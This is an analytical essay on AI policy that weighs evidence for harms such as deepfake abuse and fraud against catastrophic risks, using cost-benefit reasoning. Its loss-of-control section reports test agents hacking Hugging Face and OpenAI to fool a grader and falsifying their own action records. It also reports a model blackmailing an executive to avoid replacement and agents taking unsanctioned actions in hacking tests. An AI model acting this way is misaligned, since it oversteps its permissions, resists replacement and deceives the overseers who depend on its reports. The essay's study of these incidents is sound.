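James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, was the first person convicted under the Act. *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio, reports that he had more than 24 AI platforms and 100 web-based models on his phone. From December 2024 to June 2025, he harassed at least six women with real and fabricated nude images. He made a fake video showing one woman having sex with her father and sent it to her co-workers. He also put the faces of local boys into sexual videos.

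Cole (2026), in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, reports that local police charged the man with misdemeanours in January 2025 and that he kept harassing his victims after his release. Ohio had no law specifically on deepfakes. In September 2026 a federal judge sentenced him to 15 years.

Older offences probably account for most of Strahler's 15-year sentence, so it is weaker evidence of the new Act's effect than the headlines suggested. He also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child abuse, and the Act allows at most three years for publishing a forgery. In the same district, a man received 14 years for two child pornography crimes that included using AI to alter pictures of real children, as *Hilliard man sentenced to 14 years in prison* reports. The Act matters more where those offences don't apply, for instance when someone posts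 a single fake of an adult and never contacts her.

Enforcement against platforms has started with warnings. In the week before the removal duty took effect, the FTC sent reminders to large companies including Amazon, Meta, TikTok and X, according to the ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* (2026). On 19 May it opened a complaints site and announced penalties of up to $53,088 per violation in *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026). The next day it wrote to 12 companies that offer nudify tools and had apparently violated the Act by failing to give victims a way to request removal. Under the Act, a company whose business is making such images can comply by adding a complaints form and acting on the complaints it receives. In September the agency was still explaining to the public, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*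 (2026), what to do when a platform misses the deadline.

Minnesota has tried to ban nudification technology itself, and the EU has agreed on its own prohibitions. xAI sued in July 2026 to block the Minnesota law. Masnick (2026), who edits the technology blog Techdirt, thinks people should shun nudification apps but considers the law "ridiculously overbroad" and probably unconstitutional.

### Does existing law suffice?

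These cases support the view that general law is enough. Prosecutors used old statutes against fraudsters and child abusers, and the FTC used its general powers to make Everalbum delete its models. In 2018, seven years before the Take It Down Act, the FTC used the same powers to sue a website for publishing people's intimate images, as it noted in one of its warning letters to nudify sites. A law against deception also doesn't go out of date when the technique changes, whereas an AI-specific law has to define its target. The Take It Down Act's requirement that a forgery be indistinguishable from an authentic image could exclude an obviously flawed fake that may humiliate the victim just as much.

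New rules can also do damage. Under the Take It Down Act, a platform that leaves an illegal image up risks a penalty, but one that removes a lawful image in good faith has immunity, so the safe choice is to delete whatever anyone complains about. The removal duty also lacks the criminal offence's exemption for matters of public concern, and *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that it may reach a broader range of content. The Congressional Research Service notes that the removal provisions mention "intimate visual depictions" but not "digital forgeries", so a court could conclude that platforms needn't remove deepfakes, although the FTC reads the Act as covering them.

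The best reply is that a right does little for someone who can't detect the injury, trace the person responsible or prove what happened. A woman may not know that her face is in a police search tool. A parent tricked by a cloned voice into wiring money knows about the loss but not who called. Strahler's victims could go to the police partly because he kept contacting them, and an anonymous stranger would have been much harder to find. In Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026), experts say such prosecutions are getting more difficult. Bengio and colleagues find that tracing a fake to its maker is especially hard when the maker used an open-weight model, because no company monitors its use.

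Disclosure duties, the usual remedy for these harms, work best on companies that regulators can identify and locate. Since January 2026, California has required developers to publish a summary of the data used to train their generative models. This gives regulators and lawyers a starting point, though it won't show individuals whether their photographs are included. Labels on synthetic media, which China requires, do much less against criminals, who won't label their own fakes and can often remove watermarks. Labels may not help viewers much either. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, warning labels raised the share of AI-generated videos that people identified correctly from 10.7% to 21.6%.

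For fraud and sexual images, the more useful duties on banks and platforms don't require victims to prove whether AI was used. Someone who asks a platform to remove an intimate picture under the Take It Down Act needn't know whether it is a photograph or a fake, or who posted it. A British bank customer who is defrauded by phone can get her money back without showing that the caller's voice was cloned.

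## What evidence of catastrophic risk existed in 2023, and what exists in 2026?

Officials can count complaints from victims of fraud and fake sexual images, but they have no such record for a catastrophe that hasn't happened. The case for catastrophic-risk rules therefore depends on tests of AI models, smaller incidents and expert judgement. In May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, the case depended mostly on expert judgement.

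By February 2026, there was enough other evidence for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) to separate harms already happening from those that remained uncertain. Criminals were using AI for scams, blackmail and non-consensual sexual images, and state-linked groups were among those using it to help with hacking. Companies could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons, but nobody had shown that the models did. Governments had to weigh this evidence while the technology kept advancing, a problem the report calls an "evidence dilemma".

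### Cyberattacks

In 2023 a language model could write a convincing phishing email or a short piece of malicious code, but nobody had shown that one could run an attack by itself. Even in the spring of 2024, the best models could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

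The first detailed accounts of real attacks came from Anthropic, whose products the attackers had used. In August 2025 the company reported that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. In November it disclosed a spying campaign against about thirty targets, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group told Claude the work was legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the campaign, with people stepping in at a few decision points. The attackers got into only a small number of the targets, and Claude sometimes reported login details that didn't work.

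Anthropic was the main source of information on both campaigns and published few details that outsiders could check. The reports are good evidence that attackers were using AI to do most of the work, but weaker evidence that AI made them more successful.

Controlled tests show more clearly what models can do. AISI built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, which takes 32 steps to take over and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all the steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports. The network had weak defences and no active defenders.

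AISI then spent five months on a harder network, Zero Energy. It worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, Zero Energy had no weak path planted for a model to find. The designers gave the models one objective, to take administrative control of a protected research network, and no further help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced the results on 1 December.

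| Network | Model | Successful attempts | Median time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | Not given |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours, $429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

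The figures for the newer Mythos version come from The Decoder. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run cost about $50 and that AISI's chief executive had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes several conditions that made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer can get from them. Automated software protected the machines, but there was no security team to detect and remove an intruder. AISI disabled one Windows protection for technical reasons, and a configuration error let the models reach protected services more easily than AISI intended. The network was also small and had no real users or cloud services. On the other hand, the models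 could have done better with a larger budget or a skilled person steering them.

GPT-6 Astra did less well on real software and hardware. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, it succeeded on 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14% to 17% at each of these levels. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

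The pace of improvement matters as much as the scores. AISI measures the longest hacking task, in human working time, that a model can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over a year, the tasks would become almost six times as long at the new rate, compared with almost three times at the old one.

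Safeguards on a company's own models may not keep these abilities scarce for long. In July 2026 AISI found that leading open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap held, people could download a model that hacks about as well as GPT-6.2 Astra by the middle of 2027. But AISI cautioned that its result didn't predict whether open-weight models would match the more recent jumps in ability.

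No attack run mainly by AI is publicly known to have killed anyone or done $1 billion in damage, the level SB 53 sets for catastrophe. AISI has also not shown that these models can break into a company whose staff are actively defending its network, perhaps with AI of their own. But its results bear directly on marginal risk. Skilled people could already break into networks, but many more attackers can afford a skilled break-in at $168.

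### Biological weapons

In July 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that AI could supply some of the missing steps in making a biological weapon, though incompletely and unreliably. He warned that within two or three years it might supply all of them. His evidence came from Anthropic's own testing, which the company hadn't published in full.

Researchers have since run controlled studies comparing people who have a language model with people who have only the internet. The think tank RAND and OpenAI each published one in January 2024, and Anthropic ran a small one before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. These three tested planning or knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested novices in a laboratory for eight weeks on tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus.

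| Study | Participants | Task | Result with AI compared with internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | About a dozen small teams | Plan an attack | No significant difference in how workable the plans were |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biology experts and 50 students | Answer questions on each stage | Accuracy up 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students, neither significant |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Groups of about 8 to 10 | Draft a plan in up to two days | Average score 63%, against 25% |
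| Laboratory trial, 2026 | 153 novices | Complete the core laboratory tasks | 5.2% succeeded, against 6.6% |

The percentages in the laboratory trial represent four of 77 people with AI and five of 76 without. So few people finished that even a doubling of the success rate could have been due to chance. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the data, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore rules out a dramatic effect from the models of mid-2025, but not a moderate one.

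AI helped novices far more with work on a computer than in the laboratory trial. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The difference makes sense, since a novice in a laboratory may get a correct instruction from a chatbot and still contaminate the sample. It is hard to say how long this clumsiness will protect people, because later models may be better at spotting a novice's mistakes. The published trials also lag behind the technology. The models in the laboratory trial were more than a year old when GPT-6.2 Astra appeared.

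Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with tighter security and filters for dangerous biological requests, though it said it hadn't established that the model needed them. OpenAI took similar precautions with ChatGPT agent in July 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that multiple companies added safeguards that year because testing couldn't rule out meaningful help to novices. In effect, these companies voluntarily accepted the burden of proof that Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors had wanted the law to impose.

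Such safeguards are harder to maintain on models that anyone can modify. In October 2026, AISI reported on open-weight protein models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. The removal worked, but further training could undo it.

No biological attack on the public record depended on AI. An attacker who got correct answers from an AI model would still have to obtain materials, grow the agent, keep it stable and spread it without getting caught. Researchers can't ethically test that whole process, so experiments will never directly show whether AI can help someone cause an epidemic.

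### Loss of control

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it let outside researchers test whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without help, and they found it ineffective at this. The other evidence at the time came mostly from theory and from simple programs that found loopholes. One game-playing agent, for example, learned to circle a racecourse collecting the same rewards instead of finishing the race.

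Laboratory results became more worrying as models improved. In June 2025 Anthropic placed 16 models in a fictional company and gave them access to its email. In one version, a model could discover both that an executive planned to replace it and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. Anthropic had built the scenario to leave the model few other ways to avoid being replaced, and said it had seen nothing like this in real use. Critics could fairly say that the scenario resembled fiction and the model had continued the story in the obvious way.

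Nobody had scripted the events of July 2026, so that objection doesn't apply to them. OpenAI was testing how well several models, including one it never meant to release, could exploit software flaws. It had loosened the usual safeguards to see the models' full ability. For the test, it launched tens of thousands of agents (separate running copies of the models), each of which was supposed to work alone and without internet access.

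Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves. Stuck agents found a way to leave messages on a shared internal service, where other agents found them. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board. Two of the three investigators work for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research.

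Within hours the agents found out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. But their written reasoning shows that they expected the grading software to check how they got the answers, so they began looking for ways to fool it. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, apparently more to learn how the grading worked than to steal answers. They ran commands on dozens of the company's servers and obtained some private data. Agents later attacked OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster. The attacks were unnecessary, because OpenAI's grader never checked how the agents got their answers.

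In its reasoning, one agent wrote of the attack, "This is arguably unauthorized", and carried on. Another held off running code on Hugging Face's systems until a fellow agent told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. Agents also researched how to falsify the record of their own actions, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know about the attack while it was happening, and the company had missed earlier signs. One of its teams had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. OpenAI detected the activity on 19 July, stopped the test and locked away the model most responsible. It called the incident a "warning shot", and California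 has since sued the company over it.

The independent investigation has limits. OpenAI chose the dates it covered, which excluded the attack on the company's own network, and could remove non-public information. The investigators had six days on the premises and so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to read it, despite finding them "often-unreliable". They also acknowledge that they made some decisions about the text partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders. They stand by their conclusions, and OpenAI's own account includes the main facts, although the company had a strong commercial incentive to make them less embarrassing.

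Yann LeCun's view that such break-ins are engineering failures explains part of this account. Better isolation would have stopped the agents, and dropping the impossible tasks would have removed much of their reason to cheat. But weak isolation doesn't explain why the agents kept trying to get past it. OpenAI also found that agents had probed forbidden parts of their environment increasingly often during an earlier training run, and that training had rewarded this behavior.

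According to The Decoder, Anthropic had reported similar escapes, and METR had documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies. During a routine AISI hacking test, agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". One of the models involved was Anthropic's Mythos 5. In September 2026, AISI also reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

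These incidents were losses of control in the sense that systems acted against instructions and their operators failed to prevent it. Bengio and colleagues use the term only for cases in which people have no clear way to regain control, and in February 2026 they judged that AI systems weren't yet capable of this. The Hugging Face incident is consistent with that judgement, since OpenAI did shut the agents down, but it shows that a company can lose track of its own agents for eleven days. Bengio and colleagues also warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes a reassuring test result less informative than it was in 2023.

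### Human extinction

Evidence of extinction risk has to come from forecasts and arguments about how smaller failures might grow, because no incident can document extinction. In 2023 people relied on surveys and on forecasts such as those from the 2022 tournament. A newer study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), covers a wider range of risks. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds using the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and may then revise their ratings.

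The experts rated five risks as most severe over the following five years: dangerous capabilities in AI systems, reckless competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, extreme concentration of power, and false information. If governments and companies carried on as usual, the experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030, and 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance. With practical precautions, five risks stayed above 10%, including weapons, environmental harm and inequality. The experts evidently don't draw a sharp line between present harms and future disasters.

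In this study, a catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. That financial threshold is about 110 times the AI-related fraud losses that the FBI counted for 2025, but the study's definition still falls far short of extinction. The probabilities also look strange when combined. If the 24 risks were independent, the figures would imply a chance of almost 90% or more that at least one would cause a catastrophe within five years. The risks overlap, so the experts weren't committed to that number, but it is a reason to trust the order of the list more than the percentages. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as a summary of expert belief, not as real-world frequencies.

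A forecast of extinction also needs a reason why an AI system would disempower humanity. The usual reason is instrumental convergence, the idea that a wide range of AI systems would seek money, access and control because these help with almost any goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that this idea conflates three claims: that power may be useful for most goals, that many agents may therefore pursue some power, and that many agents may pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Only the last claim supports a forecast of catastrophe, and it doesn't follow from the other two. Thorstad uses himself as an example: he would find money useful, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

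Defenders of the argument reply that an AI system may lack those other values because training instils the wrong goals. They cite, for example, an agent that put a bucket over its head when it was supposed to minimise the number of dry tomatoes it could see. Thorstad accepts that such faults will occur and may escape notice. But he denies that they show a problem on the scale the argument requires, since a system that cared slightly too much about green tea would also be misaligned. He adds that language models understand moral limits far better than these simple programs. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and explained why.

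Other writers have tried to prove the point mathematically. Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) showed that in a simple model of decision-making, for most possible goals, an agent does better by keeping its options open. Suppose an agent can switch itself off, which leads to one outcome, or carry on, which leaves three others available. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the one it values most, carrying on is the better choice three times out of four. Thorstad argues that results of this kind don't establish catastrophic power-seeking either. The mathematics treats all goals alike, but developers don't choose goals at random, and keeping three options open falls far short of taking over the world.

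OpenAI reports that in the Hugging Face incident, some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting credentials and access that might be useful to the group. This supports the modest claim that agents will pursue some power as a means to other ends. The incident also weakens Thorstad's appeal to moral understanding, because several agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds and took part anyway. A model's answers in conversation are a poor guide to what an agent will do after days of failing at a task.

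But the agents were trying to get a passing grade, and nothing in their behaviour shows that they would have disempowered humanity to get one, or that they could have. Arguing from the incident to extinction requires assuming that future systems will be far more capable, that their aims will be far more extreme or their indifference far deeper, and that people will fail to stop them despite the warnings. Each assumption may turn out to be true, but the events of July 2026 provide evidence mainly about the third, and they give it some support.

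### Which claims of "no evidence" still hold?

In 2023, no AI system had carried out a serious cyberattack on its own, and agents had escaped their operators only in simulations and thought experiments. Both have since happened in the real world. Richards and colleagues distinguished existing from hypothetical risks in 2023, and autonomous hacking now belongs among the existing ones. Casado's later remark that powerful models had barely affected the threat landscape is also out of date.

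Chatbots can give would-be bioweapon makers more help than a search engine with planning and technical questions, but no published trial has shown that AI makes novices significantly more successful at the laboratory work itself.

Sceptics are also still right that no AI system has caused mass deaths and that nobody can measure the probability of extinction. Three years of incidents have not made that probability easier to measure, because forecasters still have no past extinctions to base an estimate on. But the absence of mass deaths is less reassuring than it sounds, because models able to break into Zero Energy appeared only in the autumn of 2026.

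## Have the two kinds of risk been held to the same standard of evidence?

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risk, saying that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had told him in an open letter that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or weapons from advanced models. Critics of discrimination rules made the same complaint. Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford University centre, called action on AI bias "a solution in search of a problem" and said there hadn't been "massive evidence of issues in AI discrimination". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, quotes all three. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) also notes that people ask for more proof about both bias and bioweapons.

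Someone who says there isn't enough evidence for a rule may mean any of five things: nobody has shown that AI can do the harm, nobody has explained how it would, nobody knows how often the harm happens, nobody knows how bad it is, or nobody has shown that the proposed rule would reduce it.

| | Discrimination rules | Catastrophic-risk rules |
|---|---|---|
| Does the hazard exist? | Yes: tests found large disparities in several products | Yes for autonomous hacking. Unproven for laboratory help with bioweapons and for permanent loss of control |
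| By what mechanism? | Clear for the health-care program, mostly inferred elsewhere | Clear for the Hugging Face attack, theoretical for extinction |
| How often does it happen? | Hardly anyone has measured it in hiring | No catastrophe so far, so estimates depend on expert judgement |
| How severe is it? | Serious for the person affected, total unknown | Anything from $1 billion in damage to extinction |
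| Does the rule reduce it? | Little sign of this in New York. Untested in Colorado and the EU | Untested |

Lawmakers didn't ask these questions evenly. New York's council and Colorado's legislature acted on evidence that automated systems can discriminate, without figures on how often hiring software did. Lofgren and her colleagues wanted evidence that models had already caused mass harm, which is much harder to provide and, for some hazards, unreasonable to require. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points out that one can predict the harm from a nuclear weapon without watching it explode. But predictions about bombs draw on well-tested physics, so the comparison makes forecasts of an AI takeover seem better supported than they are. It works better for hacking, where officials can watch a model break into a test network.

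The demand for evidence of marginal risk was uneven too. The California report advised policymakers to focus on the risk AI models add beyond that of older technology such as search engines. New York's audits compare the software's results for different groups of applicants, but they don't compare the software with the recruiters it replaced.

Some claims about catastrophe faced a lower standard of evidence. Governments adopted compute thresholds for which Bommasani and his colleagues saw no solid evidence, and the 2023 statement on extinction included no explanation of how extinction would happen.

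Part of the difference in standards is fair because some rules cost far more than others. New York requires employers to conduct a yearly audit and notify applicants, while SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. A legislature can reasonably want better evidence before imposing the more expensive rule. How much better the evidence should be depends on the size of the harm and how much of it the rule would prevent.

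### How likely is likely enough?

The cost-benefit test p × r × H > c can be rearranged to show how likely a harm of size H must be to justify a rule that costs c and prevents a share r of it:

p > c / (r × H).

The cost and the probability must cover the same period, such as a year. Suppose a rule costs $50 million a year and would prevent 5% of a $100 billion loss. It would save $5 billion if the loss occurred, so it is worth having if the yearly chance of that loss is above 1%. If the loss is $1 billion, the same rule would save $50 million, so the threshold is 100%. The table gives the threshold for other losses and levels of effectiveness.

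| Size of the loss | Rule prevents 1% | Rule prevents 5% | Rule prevents 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | Never worth it | 100% | 25% |
| $10 billion | 50% | 10% | 2.5% |
| $100 billion | 5% | 1% | 0.25% |

These costs are invented, but $1 billion is also SB 53's property damage threshold for a catastrophe. A rule that cost $50 million a year and prevented 5% of such losses would break even only if one happened every year. To justify the rule, legislators would need to expect larger disasters or think it would prevent more than 5% of the losses.

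Suppose it is certain that biased software costs rejected applicants $2 billion every year, and a rule against it costs $200 million. The rule isn't worth having if it prevents 5% of the harm, which saves $100 million, but it is worth having if it prevents 15%, which saves $300 million. More proof that the harm exists wouldn't help to tell these cases apart, because they differ only in r, the share of the harm that the rule prevents.

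An equal standard of evidence can therefore require different probabilities for different rules. A 1% chance of harm can be enough to justify one rule, while even certain harm is not enough to justify another. People who call documented-harm rules overdue because the harm is beyond dispute have established p but still have to establish r. People who call catastrophic-risk rules premature because catastrophe is unlikely have to show that its probability is below the threshold for the particular rule they oppose.

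By the same formula, a $50 million rule against AI-related fraud would be worth its cost if it prevented about 5.6% of the $893 million in losses that the FBI counted in 2025. The experts in the Delphi study gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if nothing changed, and one of their definitions of catastrophe was a loss above $100 billion. A rule that cost $250 million over five years and prevented 5% of a $100 billion loss would be worth its cost if the probability of that loss was above 5%, which would hold even if the experts had overstated the danger fourfold. But nobody has measured whether any existing rule prevents 5% of such a loss.

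American judges have used similar reasoning since 1947, when Learned Hand wrote that a person is negligent if they fail to take a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it guarded against, multiplied by the chance of that harm. Richard Posner, also a judge, reversed this calculation in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. He divided what the government spent on preventing a disaster by the loss the disaster would cause, to find the probability that the spending implied. The United States spent $2 billion a year on biodefence, and he put the loss from an attack that killed 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion, which implied a yearly chance of 1 in 500,000. Posner thought the true chance was much higher and concluded that the country should spend more. Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?* replied that he had left out military, intelligence and medical spending, and guessed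 that the full total implied a chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000.

In *The Big One*, a review of Posner's book, Parson (2007) found a more basic fault: Posner's calculation left out how much a preventive measure would reduce the risk. If no available measure makes a disaster less likely, the right amount to spend on prevention is nothing, however terrible the disaster. The right amount may also be far less than the expected loss if a cheap measure would remove the danger altogether.

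The formula also puts a number on the harm of discrimination, which Müller and Spielkamp's rights-based view forbids. Their view is a good reason to ban discrimination without first adding up the damage, as Illinois did. It is a weaker defence of audits, because an audit that does not reduce discrimination does not protect anyone's rights.

### When nobody knows the probability

Narayanan and Kapoor object that no one can justify a particular probability of human extinction. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, answers that forecasters can split the event into parts that do have precedents. The first is whether developers will build AI that outperforms people generally, as existing systems already do at chess and Go. The second is whether such a system would pursue the wrong goal, like the program that was supposed to sort data quickly and deleted it instead.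 The third is how likely a more capable species is to wipe out a less capable one, and here he cites the animals that people and invasive species have driven to extinction. Multiplying the three probabilities gives an estimate for the whole event.

Splitting a forecast into three parts makes the reasoning easier to inspect but doesn't remove much of the doubt. If a forecaster can say only that each part has a 10% to 90% chance, the product can be anything from 0.1% to 73%. That range is too wide to be a useful forecast, but it can still settle a decision, because a legislator needs to know only whether the probability is above the threshold for acting. If the threshold for a cheap reporting duty is 0.01%, the whole range lies above it. The legislator still has to accept the 10% minimum for each part, and a sceptic who thinks a machine takeover is impossible won't.

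The British government's Stern Review of climate change, which the California report cites as a model, gave an estimate that was uncertain but still useful. It put the cost of cutting emissions at about 1% of world output a year and the cost of not cutting them at 5% to 20%. Economists could disagree about where in that range the true figure lay and still conclude that cutting emissions would cost less.

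Parson describes a case that went the other way. Before the Brookhaven National Laboratory started a new particle collider in 2000, physicists assessed the remote chance that it would create a form of matter that converted the whole Earth. Posner priced that outcome at $600 trillion and put its probability at 1 in 10 million a year. Over ten years the risk came to about $500 million, enough to turn a project worth $400 million into one that lost $100 million. But a European team had put the chance at no more than 1 in 500 million, which cut the cost of the risk to $10 million and justified running the collider. The Brookhaven team's limits ranged from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 500 billion. With estimates that far apart, people could justify either running the collider or cancelling it by choosing the estimate that suited them.

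Very large losses cause the same problem. American regulators value a life at around $10 million, which puts the extinction of eight billion people at $80 quadrillion. A rule that cost $50 million and prevented 5% of that loss would be worth having if the chance of extinction were above 1 in 80 million. Nobody can tell 1 in 80 million from zero, so this test would justify almost any rule, and almost any objection to one. An opponent could say that the rule would delay a vaccine against an engineered plague and so raise the chance of extinction by one in a billion. That increase would be valued at $80 million, more than the rule's cost.

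*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, an economics paper, arrives at enormous sums even though it counts only people now alive. At the usual value of a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head. If the risk is spread over two decades, spending 5% of national income each year could be justified, depending on how effective the spending is. Parson's objection to Posner applies here too, since no one knows how much safety that money would buy.

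Legislators can avoid most of this problem by leaving out extinction and asking whether preventing losses of $1 billion to $100 billion would justify a rule. Several process rules might meet that test. A long halt to AI development probably wouldn't, so its supporters have to rely on the risk of extinction and accept that estimates of that risk are weak.

### Do forecasts deserve any weight?

Forecasters now have a track record on AI that others can check. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

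Some of the forecasts were far too low. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. In December 2024, the median forecast in a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics, until about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though nobody had formally validated the result when he wrote. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July.

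The timing of Todd's review exaggerates the pattern somewhat. He scored forecasts for the end of 2026 in October, when AI had already passed the low ones but the high ones still had two months to run. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a finished year, and its results are more favorable to forecasters. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The clearest failure, and a serious one for anyone writing rules on catastrophic risk, was on Cybench, a hacking benchmark where forecasts were 20 percentage points too low.

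None of these predictions concerned harm. Most forecasters, including Todd, also correctly expected AI to have no large effect on employment or the size of the economy by now. A superforecaster who gave extinction a low probability because she expected slow progress should raise that probability. If she instead expected people to have time to respond, the scores are less of a problem for her forecast, though they still mean people would have less time.

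Superforecasters have a worse record than AI experts at predicting AI capabilities. This undermines one reason a legislator might have had for trusting the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk in the 2022 tournament over the AI experts' higher one, namely that superforecasters have the better general record.

Discrimination rules have hardly any comparable record. New York's council in effect predicted that applicants would read the audits and avoid biased employers, and that prediction turned out badly. If legislatures had to state how much discrimination they expected a rule to prevent, researchers could score those forecasts too.

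### Preparing for the worst

Tokson also makes an argument that is meant to work without probabilities. When nobody can calculate the odds and one possible outcome is catastrophic, he recommends maximin, which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is the least bad. He says many scholars of regulation accept some version of this rule, and that it favours regulating AI early over waiting.

Maximin leads to odd decisions if taken literally. Suppose a testing rule would halve the chance of an engineered pandemic. The worst outcome is a pandemic with or without the rule, but the rule adds the cost of the tests. A legislature that strictly followed maximin would therefore not pass it. Tokson avoids this by asking whether a rule "reduces a meaningful catastrophic risk", but deciding which risks are meaningful requires a judgement about probability.

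Critics of maximin also complain that it ignores what people know about the odds, and that caution can have a terrible worst case too. A country that held back AI might lack a treatment for the next natural pandemic. There are also too many possible catastrophes to prepare for them all. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that a society facing several at once shouldn't necessarily avert them all, even if averting each one would be worth the cost on its own. Each policy changes the value of the others, so a legislature that approves defences against AI, asteroids and bioterrorism one at a time can end up doing too much.

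Maximin, which judges policies by their worst possible outcomes, is also a poor way to treat the two kinds of risk equally. A rule against fraud or biased hiring would almost never change the worst thing that could happen to a country, so documented harms would almost always rank below catastrophic risks, however many people they hurt.

The precautionary principle is a legal principle similar to maximin. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) defends a version in which a lack of scientific certainty does not excuse failing to act on a grave threat. The article uses this principle to argue that governments have a duty, under the human right to life, to regulate AI that might cause extinction. This answers the claim that governments must wait for proof, but it leaves open how much they should do, since requiring a one-page incident form and banning large models would both count as acting.

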